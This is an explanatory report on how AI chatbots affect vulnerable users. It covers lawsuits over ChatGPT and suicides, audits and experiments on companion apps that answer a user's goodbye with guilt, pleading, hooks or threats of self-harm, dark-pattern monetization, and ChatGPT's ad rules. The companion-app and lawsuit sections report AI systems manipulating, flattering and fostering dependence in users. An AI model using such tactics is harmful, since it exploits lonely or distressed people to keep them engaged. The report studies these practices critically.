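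In October 2025, the children's media group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, but still missed harmful patterns that built up over many exchanges. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found large improvements. However, the model still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots, the one form of distress whose remedy would directly reduce use of the company's product.

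The company's own figures are harder to interpret. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had reduced poor replies by 65% to 80%, which means that 20% to 35% of the earlier failures remained. More recently, it has given its models short "safety summaries" that carry forward context relevant to a user's safety. It reported that on GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the added context, so this safeguard, at least, does not seem to make the models much less popular.

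OpenAI said in a post on how it handles crises that ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to a helpline, while a small team of human reviewers, who can ban accounts, examines conversations in which someone appears to be planning to hurt others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of messages and cannot keep up. One of them, Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

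People working on ChatGPT read private chats for reasons other than user distress. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents that show people reading users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. The company might not be able to simply move those readers to crisis work, which needs different training, but the practice weakens any suggestion that privacy alone prevents people from reading such conversations. Firms decide how many people to pay to read them, and for what purpose, partly on financial grounds.

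### What the lawsuits claim

Adam Raine, a California teenager, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and was talking to it about suicide by March 2025. He died on April 11, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update cannot have played a part. His parents' lawsuit, filed in August 2025, concerns GPT-4o more generally. According to Fortune (2025), the suit alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety. The family's lawyer also hopes to prove that rushing the model to market raised OpenAI's valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

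The public evidence supports these accusations unevenly. Employees' testimony that OpenAI tracked return rates does not show that anyone kept a suicidal boy talking to lengthen his sessions. To prove that, the family would need internal records of how the company decided when a conversation should stop. The claim about haste has become more specific. Law360's *OpenAI Reduced Suicide Safety Before Teen Died, Parents Say* reports that an amended complaint alleges OpenAI removed longstanding suicide prevention measures and cut short its safety testing in the months before the boy died.

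According to PolitiFact, OpenAI says that the complaint quotes selected parts of the chats and that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. A lawyer for the family called it disingenuous for OpenAI to shift the blame, since the chatbot had also offered to write a suicide note. Both descriptions may be accurate. The referrals are evidence against indifference, but they do not cancel out replies that undermined them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that ChatGPT had also discouraged Raine from confiding in his family.

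Later lawsuits attribute users' engagement to ChatGPT's design. In November 2025, the family of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey said ChatGPT had caused him addiction and depression before his death, which they too blame on a deliberate choice to curtail testing (Fortune, 2025). In 404 Media's *'Tell Everyone'*, the former partner of Austin Gordon, who died at 40, describes his alleged emotional reliance on the chatbot. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the product's design led to her daughter's death.

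Three suits from October 2026 make the strongest claims. In a press release, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the plaintiffs, says that ChatGPT exploited users' vulnerabilities to make them dependent. One suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, who died after three months of philosophical conversations with a product that the complaint describes as designed to maximize engagement. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering. Habib's case fits the group's theory imperfectly, because he had no known vulnerability for the chatbot to exploit when he started.

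Some harms attributed to chatbots could occur under any business model, even one that doesn't depend on engagement. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, and that he ended up in the hospital. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that he is suing and claims the chatbot's treatment advice broke California law.

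State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists eight suits they filed on October 14, 2026, in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share lawyers and much of the text of their complaints, so their agreement does not amount to eight independent findings. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. They also present some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. OpenAI's admission about the thumbs-up reward will help the states show that it trained a flattering model, but it will not help them show intent, because the same document describes a mistake.

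Florida had sued on similar grounds in June, so courts in nine states are now set to consider many of the same claims. In California, the courts have gathered many of the private suits into one proceeding in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and Tech Justice Law expects its new suits to join it. No jury appears to have ruled on the engagement claims yet.

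## Companion apps that resist a user's goodbye

Proving that OpenAI tried to keep people talking would require its internal records, but an outsider can test companion apps for something similar by saying goodbye and reading the reply. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports 1,200 such tests across six apps. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to delay the user's exit.

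People can close an app without a word, so the researchers first checked how many say goodbye. They searched three sets of real conversations for 60 common expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg". Users said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that dates from 2008, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion. The rate was 11.8% in 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the longest ones did. A reply that tries to keep people from leaving will therefore reach the heaviest users most often. None of these conversations came from the five apps that were found to use such replies, so people may say goodbye more or less often on those apps.

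### What the apps replied

The six apps were PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, so no real person was leaving. It chatted for four exchanges and then sent a stock goodbye, such as "It's time for me to head out." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Two researchers sorted the replies independently and rarely disagreed.

The manipulative replies used six tactics. The most common, used in 34% of the replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In 21%, the companion claimed that it would suffer, for instance by saying that it existed solely for the user. In 20%, it pressed for a response, complaining in one case that the user had not even answered it. In 16%, it offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie it had taken that day. In 13%, it acted out holding the user back, for example by grabbing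 their arm and telling them they were not going. In 3%, it carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Some replies combined tactics, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none. The current paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it would give 31%. Earlier press reports gave 43%, which matches neither average and probably comes from an earlier version of the paper. The phrase "nearly half" in the current version's closing discussion also looks like a leftover from an earlier version.

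An app's source of income does not neatly explain how often it resists a user's goodbye. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, yet they had the two highest rates and the lowest of the five. Flourish is a more striking contrast. It focuses on mental health, sold no premium extras and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave, but it differs from the others in too many ways to show which difference matters.

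### What the replies did to people

In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Participants then chose a goodbye and received either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than a friendly farewell did. The most effective was the hook, in which Jessie said there was one more thing to say before they left. Participants who saw it sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the friendly farewell. That is nearly 16 times as many; the paper's headline figure of 14 times counts only the increase. They also stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. These ratios are large because hardly anyone lingers after a friendly goodbye; the extra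 time was only 82 seconds.

Questionnaires suggested that curiosity explained much of the hook's effect. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because they wrote back to object and then left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of these effects. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued past the goodbye. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person whose companion had acted out grabbing their arm offered to come back after 8 p.m.

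A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hook after conversations of 5 and 15 minutes. It worked equally well after both, and people who received it didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who received a neutral farewell did. The hook therefore doesn't seem to depend on a bond with the companion.

The participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Some may have had nothing better to do, while others may have been eager to finish a job. They did not know they would receive 17 cents for each extra minute, so money does not explain why they stayed. Real users who need to sleep or go to work might resist the app more, or they might stay and lose something more valuable than a minute of spare time.

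### Whether manipulation pays

The last experiment tested whether these replies might drive customers away. Another 1,137 adults read a short exchange in which a fictional company's companion responded to a goodbye. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would want to stop using the app, whether they would criticize it to others and whether the company should be liable. The experiments' three final samples add up to 3,458 adults, and the first was not nationally representative, although the paper gives a total of 3,300 nationally representative adults.

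The table combines average behavior in the live chats with average ratings from this last experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Wish to quit | Would criticize the app | Company liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| One more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 | 64 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 | 76 |
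| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 | 61 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 | 66 |
| Needing the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 | 76 |

Grabbing the user's arm and pleading with them seem bad for business, since they gained less than a minute of extra use and raised the wish to quit by 24 to 28 points. The hook gained the most time. Participants judged it more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but its other ratings, including the wish to quit, did not differ from the farewell's by more than chance could explain.

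Suppose an app earns one cent in advertising for each extra minute, and a paying subscriber is worth $60. Grabbing the user's arm adds 47 seconds, or about 0.8 cents, so it would have to work about 7,600 times to make up for one subscriber who quit because of it. The hook adds about 1.4 cents each time, and the experiment did not detect that it drove anyone away. These prices are invented, but the asymmetry would hold over a wide range of them. A firm that watched its cancellations and bad reviews would learn to drop the crude tactics and keep the effective one. Concern for reputation, which should help restrain these companies, would then make the manipulation subtler without ending it.

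The ratings measure intentions, though, and people who say they would quit an imaginary app may keep using a real one. The experiments also tested each reply only once. Someone who hears every night that there is one more thing to say may stop believing it, or grow irritated enough to leave. De Freitas and colleagues list the effect of repeated exposure as an open question.

### How companion apps charge

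Most companion apps let people chat for free and then sell them something more. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded how five popular apps did this in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They followed a fixed script on each app, from creating an account to buying and canceling a subscription, and noted every "dark pattern", a design that benefits the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not.

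All five apps sold subscriptions and their own currency, which users bought with real money and spent on items for the companion or on more and better generated content. Prices in an invented currency make it harder for users to see how much they are spending, and an unspent balance gives them a reason to come back. Linky also let users spend its currency on random draws of cards, some rarer than others, which Rauh and colleagues class as gambling. HiWaifu showed an unskippable full-screen video advertisement every time users opened a chat.

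Several apps used the companion itself to sell. Replika displayed it behind the subscription screen, and it expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. Paradot told users that their companion was forming memories, then asked them to upgrade to read those memories. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave the relationship a level that rose with certain actions and unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". All three also gave users some form of currency for opening the app each day, and Linky showed this reward on its subscription page.

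Some of this is ordinary marketing, and the researchers did not always agree on what counted as a dark pattern. They disagreed, for example, about a companion thanking a user for a purchase. Shop assistants also thank customers, but customers don't usually think of them as partners. A user who thinks of the companion as a partner may find it harder to treat the purchase as only a purchase.

Rauh and colleagues also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Linky's asked why they would do that, and Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel. HiWaifu's character mildly guilt-tripped them and then walked away. These were single replies, so they do not show how often each app behaves this way. This kind of goodbye matters far more to the company than one at the end of an evening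 because it also ends the user's payments.

### Arguments that use up free messages

People who have been in a relationship with a chatbot for months describe similar behavior. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The researchers looked for recurring behavior in the interviews and excerpts.

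Participants described companions that ended nearly every message with a question, asked for reassurance and objected to their users' other relationships. One woman had to swear to her companion every morning that she loved it, but it refused to believe her. Another decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When a third tried to break up with a jealous character on Character.AI, the character threatened to kill itself.

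Chen and Hiniker call such behavior "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that people serve the product's interests instead of their own. Most people try to make peace after a quarrel and comfort a partner who seems hurt. With a commercial companion, these good instincts can lead people to use the app more and spend more on it.

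The clearest link to money came from a 23-year-old woman who used the app BIMOBIMO. When they argued, her AI boyfriend would angrily block her, and she had to win it back. The arguments quickly used up her fixed daily allowance of free messages, and then she had to pay for more. Under a limit like this, the company earns more when users quarrel with their companions. Her account does not show that anyone designed the quarrels for that purpose, and she was the only participant quoted as describing this.

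Chen and Hiniker write that the companions "are designed to" hold on to users, but their evidence comes from what users saw. Five of the 16 participants had relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, which their makers do not sell as romantic partners. When one man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, its reply expressed worry that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. The study recruited through online communities, and some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, so their experiences may be more intense than most.

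### Relief from loneliness

Lonely people are a core part of the market for companion apps, and many have good reason to value the apps. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that, according to Replika's chief executive and investors, people use the app because they are lonely, and it helps. Reviews are consistent with this. Nearly a fifth of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and the Replika reviews that mentioned it gave an average of 4.7 stars, compared with just under 4 for the rest.

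In an experiment in April 2023, the researchers tested whether talking to a chatbot reduces loneliness. Participants spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing, and filled in a loneliness questionnaire before and after. On a scale of 0 to 100, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing. It fell by about 3 points in the YouTube group, but that could have been chance. In a fifth group, people who believed that the chatbot was human also became less lonely.

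The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one. The researchers had excluded 305 of their 601 recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the questionnaire, but they found the same pattern when they included those people. In a longer experiment, talking to a companion for 15 minutes a day consistently reduced participants' loneliness over a week. Further tests suggested that feeling heard mattered more than how competently the chatbot kept up the conversation. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, people who started out lonelier also felt relief.

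*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion app improved students' wellbeing compared with that of students who did not receive it. It also cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to prevent their suicide. These self-reports cannot show what would have happened without the app, but a small percentage of a large user base could be many people.

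In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions eager to form a relationship and others distant. After four weeks, people who used the eager versions had no better emotional or social health (which included loneliness) than the rest, but they felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. At the end of the month, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model.

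These results are compatible with the loneliness experiments. Participants in the British trial also felt better right after talking to the eager versions, although this effect shrank over the month. A conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening without making a person less lonely a month later. The trial mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it provides less evidence on whether either kind is better than no chatbot.

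More worryingly, 23% of participants grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that eager versions caused this in one extra person for every 23 who used them instead of distant versions.

Even if the relief is real and lasting, it does not justify the tactics in the audit, because lonely users get that relief from the conversation and the tactics begin only after they have decided to end it.

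### Who wrote the tactics, and whom they affect most

Nobody outside the companies knows whether anyone designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that they could come from developers' instructions, training that rewards engagement, or a side effect of other training. A language model that has learned from many love stories might write like a clingy partner without any of these causes. The replies appeared after only four exchanges, so they seem to be part of the apps' normal behavior rather than a response to what a companion has learned about a particular user.

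Users may have written some of the possessive behavior themselves. Character.AI offers millions of user-created characters, and the audit sampled popular ones. A user also created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a character from a book who has a mental illness. The companies still have influence because they choose which characters to promote. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot paid users in the apps' currencies for creating popular characters. If clingy characters get more use, these payments reward people for making them, even if nobody at the company asked for them.

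It is also unknown whether distressed users are more susceptible. None of the farewell experiments selected people for loneliness, grief or crisis, and the simulated user in the audit only made small talk. The hook worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15, which suggests that users don't have to be especially vulnerable for it to work. Guilt might be different because, as De Freitas and colleagues point out, people usually feel it in close relationships. An experiment in which people talk to an unfamiliar companion could easily miss guilt's effect on someone who has confided in the same companion every night since a bereavement.

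In the British trial, people who felt sadder when conversations ended were more likely to want AI companionship in future, but the trial sampled the general population. The companies could use their own records to compare how long people stay after saying goodbye when they have recently written about despair and when they have not.

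## Advertising in ChatGPT and Meta AI

Companion apps may earn more from advertisers by delaying a user's goodbye, but general assistants now carry ads too. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. It bars them from conversations about grief, loneliness and serious debt, and the published measurements do not show that its ads target people in distress. But OpenAI has narrowed this protection since announcing it. The rule originally covered whole subjects, and now applies only when OpenAI's systems recognize that a conversation is sensitive.

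### How an ad reaches a conversation

ChatGPT shows ads on its Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, but not on more expensive plans. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, a separate system selects the ad, which usually appears below the reply with a label. By default the chatbot has no access to the ad, and OpenAI states that ads do not influence the chatbot's answers. This differs from laboratory tests in which the operator instructs the chatbot itself to promote a sponsor.

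Advertisers describe the conversations in which they want to appear in ordinary language, using what OpenAI calls "context hints". Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and that an auction follows. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the auction as second-price and weighted by relevance, with advertisers paying by the view or by the click.

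In a textbook auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose someone asks how to sleep better, and a mattress shop bids $2 a click with a relevance score of 0.3, while a supplement seller bids $1 with a score of 0.9. The supplement seller wins, 0.9 to 0.6, and pays the lowest price that would still have won, about 67 cents (0.6 divided by 0.9). OpenAI's formula may differ, but the operator of any such auction earns more by better predicting what each person will click on.

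When a user has personalization switched on, OpenAI may choose ads using past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads, as well as the current chat. Users who turn this off can still see ads based on the current chat. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a version in which users must opt in to personalization, so the default may vary by location. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

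Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not the conversations, memories or names behind them. They see a user's words only if the user chooses to message them through an ad. But a company that asked to appear beside conversations about insomnia can guess why someone clicked its ad. John Battelle, a writer on the technology business, sums up the pledges in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) as a promise not to sell people's data while leasing it in aggregate and targeting them personally.

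OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. It relies on the age a user gives and on a model that estimates age from signals such as the hours when someone is active and the topics they discuss. For people who use ChatGPT without logging in, OpenAI limits ads to those suitable for all ages, so a 15-year-old who never logs in may still see advertising.

### From barred subjects to barred conversations

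OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published on January 16, 2026, that no ads would appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" during the test. Senator Markey's office repeated this promise in a letter that month and called it an important safeguard. OpenAI never presented the promise as permanent. According to AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were but it was wrong*, the company already planned to "expand responsibly" into such subjects when the test began.

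The expansion came in stages, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026). In April, the company stopped blocking ads by default in conversations involving medical, legal or financial advice. In July, it set out which health and finance advertisers could apply for approval, and in which countries. In August, it allowed legal services to advertise in the United States. The latest version, from November, gives more detail on the conversations where ads are still barred.

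Separate rules now cover which conversations can carry ads and what companies can advertise. The table shows both sets of rules for the subjects most closely related to distress. Health and financial advertisers in the middle column need case-by-case approval from OpenAI.

| Subject | Conversations without ads | Ads that OpenAI may accept in the US | Ads that remain barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | A sensitive condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend; significant mental distress; a suicide or self-harm crisis | Health insurance, hospitals, dental care, medical tests, supplements, minor cosmetic procedures | Diet pills, detox programs, health coaching, experimental therapies |
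| Money | Serious financial hardship; unstable housing | Credit cards, personal loans, mortgages, insurance, investing | Debt settlement, debt assistance, credit repair |
| Law | Urgent legal jeopardy | Services from licensed professionals | Legal services outside the US |
| Relationships | Grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT | None listed | Dating apps, adult companion apps, sexual services |
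| Gambling | Any discussion of gambling | Casino hotels, if gambling is not the focus | Betting, lotteries, poker for cash prizes |

These rules are stricter in some ways than the January promise, which did not mention grief, loneliness or emotional dependence. They also bar ads for health products that prey on body image or distress. But they drop an important protection, the blanket exclusion, so an ad can now appear with a question about health or money unless something in the conversation marks it as sensitive. OpenAI says a passing reference to a sensitive subject may not be enough to prevent an ad.

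OpenAI has not always made this clear to users. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* found in August that the company had updated its February launch post three times without changing the original wording about sensitive or regulated topics. On the help page, OpenAI changed "health" to "personal health", which few readers will notice.

### What outsiders have measured

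Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa published the first detailed outside study, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they used the characteristics of real neighborhoods to create 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and races. The accounts sent 335 different prompts over more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about three ads per hundred conversations.

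Accounts associated with lower median household incomes were more likely to see ads, and each additional $1,000 of income multiplied the odds by 0.98. If that effect is constant across incomes, an extra $50,000 cuts the odds by nearly two thirds. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but they warn that their sample was too small for this to be conclusive. Retail and information companies placed about 57% of the ads, which were clearly separate from ChatGPT's replies.

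The study does not explain the income gap. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. Low income is also not the same as distress. Still, the finding matters because a bad purchase does more harm to people with little money. The gap could be wider among real users, since those who can afford a more expensive plan see no ads. Three of the researchers returned to the question of who sees ads in an October article for the Brookings Institution, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

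On July 23, the marketing software company SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts, such as requests for the best product of some kind, through ChatGPT in the United States (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). ChatGPT showed ads on 25.94% of them. The rate was 28.69% for healthcare prompts, 15.21% for finance and 12.76% for relationships.

SE Ranking found that 14.35% of ads were unrelated to the prompt. It converted prompts and ads into numbers that represent their meaning, and counted an ad as off topic if it was no closer to its own prompt than to randomly chosen ones. A question about dating apps for a serious relationship brought up an ad for a clothing retailer, and one about a newspaper subscription brought up an ad for a Texas electricity company. In the relationships category, 51.1% of ads were off topic, compared with 5% in healthcare.

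The healthcare rate does not show that a safeguard failed, as Search Engine Journal explains, though it sounds alarming next to the January promise. SE Ranking did not publish its prompts, and a request to compare dental plans counts as healthcare without revealing anything about the person's health. SE Ranking found ads on only 2.64% of healthcare prompts in Google's AI Mode, but that figure comes from a different set of prompts, collected 23 days earlier. SE Ranking also sells a tool for tracking such ads, so it gains from interest in the subject.

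The irrelevant ads suggest that ChatGPT's ad system was still crude in July. OpenAI cannot reliably show newspaper ads to newspaper readers, so it is probably not yet good at showing loan ads to users in moments of despair. However, OpenAI also relies on automated systems to recognize conversations where no ad should appear, and neither study tested those systems. Researchers could test them by sending ChatGPT matched pairs of questions, one with signs of distress and one without, and comparing the ads.

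OpenAI's own evidence is more limited. In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), the company reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. Like the averages in its A/B tests, these figures could hide harm to a small group.

### Meta's approach and an episode from 2017

Meta keeps advertising further from its chatbot's replies on the screen, but it uses what people write and say to Meta AI to choose the ads they see on its social networks, such as Facebook and Instagram. According to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), the company excludes users in the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea from this practice. Meta has also said that it will not use conversations about sensitive topics such as health, political views and sexual orientation, though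 it is unclear how it will identify them.

These exclusions resemble the categories of sensitive data in privacy law. They would cover a conversation about depression, but they do not obviously cover one about debt, a divorce or having no friends. OpenAI's rules name all three, at least when they are serious. Meta's method is also harder to notice. A ChatGPT user who sees an ad under a reply can guess what prompted it, but someone who sees a loan ad on Instagram two days after talking to Meta AI may not connect the two.

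Meta has faced questions about emotional targeting before. In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook staff in Australia claimed that the company could monitor posts, photos and other activity to tell when young users, some of them still at school, felt stressed, anxious, useless or like a failure. Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, relied on anonymous and aggregated data, and had never been used to target ads. It also admitted that the research had bypassed its usual review.

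If that reply is accurate, the episode is not an example of exploitation, but it still shows that staff at an advertising company thought marketers would be interested in teenagers' low moments, and that the company's internal review did not stop them from preparing the material.

### OpenAI's need for money

In 2024, Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a last resort. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) links OpenAI's later move to advertising to internal documents, first reported by The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

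OpenAI has since grown quickly but still loses money. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On those figures, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. In December, Fortune relayed a report that annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

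Advertising was a small part of this at first. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites reports that ads reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, which would be 0.2% of $50 billion. The figure has probably risen since, as OpenAI has extended the test to more countries. In *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, the company promises more markets and formats, including "more native ways" for businesses to reach users.

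Losses on this scale make it harder for OpenAI to turn advertisers away, though they do not prove that it will exploit anyone. Lenders, insurers and health companies tend to pay well for online advertising. OpenAI gives a different reason for the wider range of advertisers, saying it can allow them once its review systems have matured. Both explanations may be true. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising is central to the business. Those safeguards had hardly been tested when advertising made up 0.2% of revenue.

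### Distress that looks like shopping

A rule that keeps ads out of sensitive conversations protects people only when the system can detect that a conversation is sensitive. Many people in trouble ask practical questions. A man who has lost his job and fallen behind on his rent may ask only which personal loans pay out fastest. A woman with an eating disorder may ask for filling meals under 300 calories. People without these problems could ask the same questions.

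Better detection would not solve this, because the conversation may contain no evidence of hardship. Suppose 100,000 people ask ChatGPT to help them choose a loan, 20,000 of them are in serious hardship, and 5,000 of those mention it. A perfect detector of stated hardship would keep ads away from those 5,000 but let lenders advertise to the other 15,000. A block on ads alongside all financial advice, like the one OpenAI lifted in April, would protect all 20,000. It would also cost OpenAI the ad income from the other 80,000 people, some of whom might have found a better loan through an ad.

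Limits on what companies can advertise protect users even when their distress goes undetected. As long as OpenAI enforces its rules, nobody will see an ad for diet pills or a betting site. But OpenAI may approve ads for products that can harm someone in the wrong circumstances, such as personal loans, credit cards, supplements and cosmetic procedures. Gross and van Kolfschooten gave the last two as hypothetical examples, and both are now eligible for approval in the United States.

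ChatGPT's memory of past chats could reduce the problem or make it worse. If the man had told ChatGPT a week earlier that he had lost his job, it might have enough information to recognize his loan question as a sign of hardship. OpenAI allows past chats to affect which ad is relevant, but describes its placement safeguards in terms of the content and context of "a conversation". It does not make clear whether an earlier disclosure would keep ads away from a later question, or whether the ad system ignores memories of sensitive chats. If past chats counted only toward relevance, his disclosure could help a lender reach him without giving him any protection.

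The ad system might also learn to find distressed people without anyone intending it. Deda notes that OpenAI has added bidding aimed at conversions (purchases or sign-ups) and that the system can learn from them. If people in hardship accept expensive loans more readily, a system that predicts sign-ups will tend to show them more loan ads. It doesn't need a category for distress, just as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues could identify its targets by their favorite color. It is unknown whether this happens in ChatGPT, but OpenAI could check whether loan ads appear more often to users who have recently disclosed money trouble.

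Critics also worry that advertising could change the chatbot itself. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that the advertiser becomes a second customer, whose needs gradually displace the user's. Quartz reports that Anthropic, which has promised to keep ads out of Claude, thinks even unobjectionable ads create pressure to increase engagement. OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent, but ads earn money per view or click, so longer use brings in more revenue.

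OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned the week the test began. In a *New York Times* essay, which Currier (2026) excerpts, Hitzig compared the company's choices to Facebook's mistakes. The comparison is a prediction about incentives, so it could hold even if the first ads were as harmless as Battelle thought they looked.

Competition offers some restraint. According to Quartz, downloads of Anthropic's app rose by 32% as the company promoted having no ads, and the AI search company Perplexity began withdrawing its own ads because executives feared that users would doubt its answers. Customers seem to care about ads they can see, but they would find it much harder to punish a company for showing more loan ads to people in debt, since each user sees only their own ads.

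### The case for ads

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and OpenAI defends advertising mainly by arguing that it funds access, letting people use better tools with fewer limits whatever their income. This argument is especially strong for vulnerable users. The participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study who could not afford $200 for therapy would gain little from an ad-free chatbot that cost $20 a month.

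Search engines show that offering a free service in exchange for showing ads can be worthwhile but has drawbacks. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* notes that Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, once expected ad-funded search engines to be biased toward advertisers and away from consumers. Google now earns most of its revenue from ads, and billions of people use its search engine for free.

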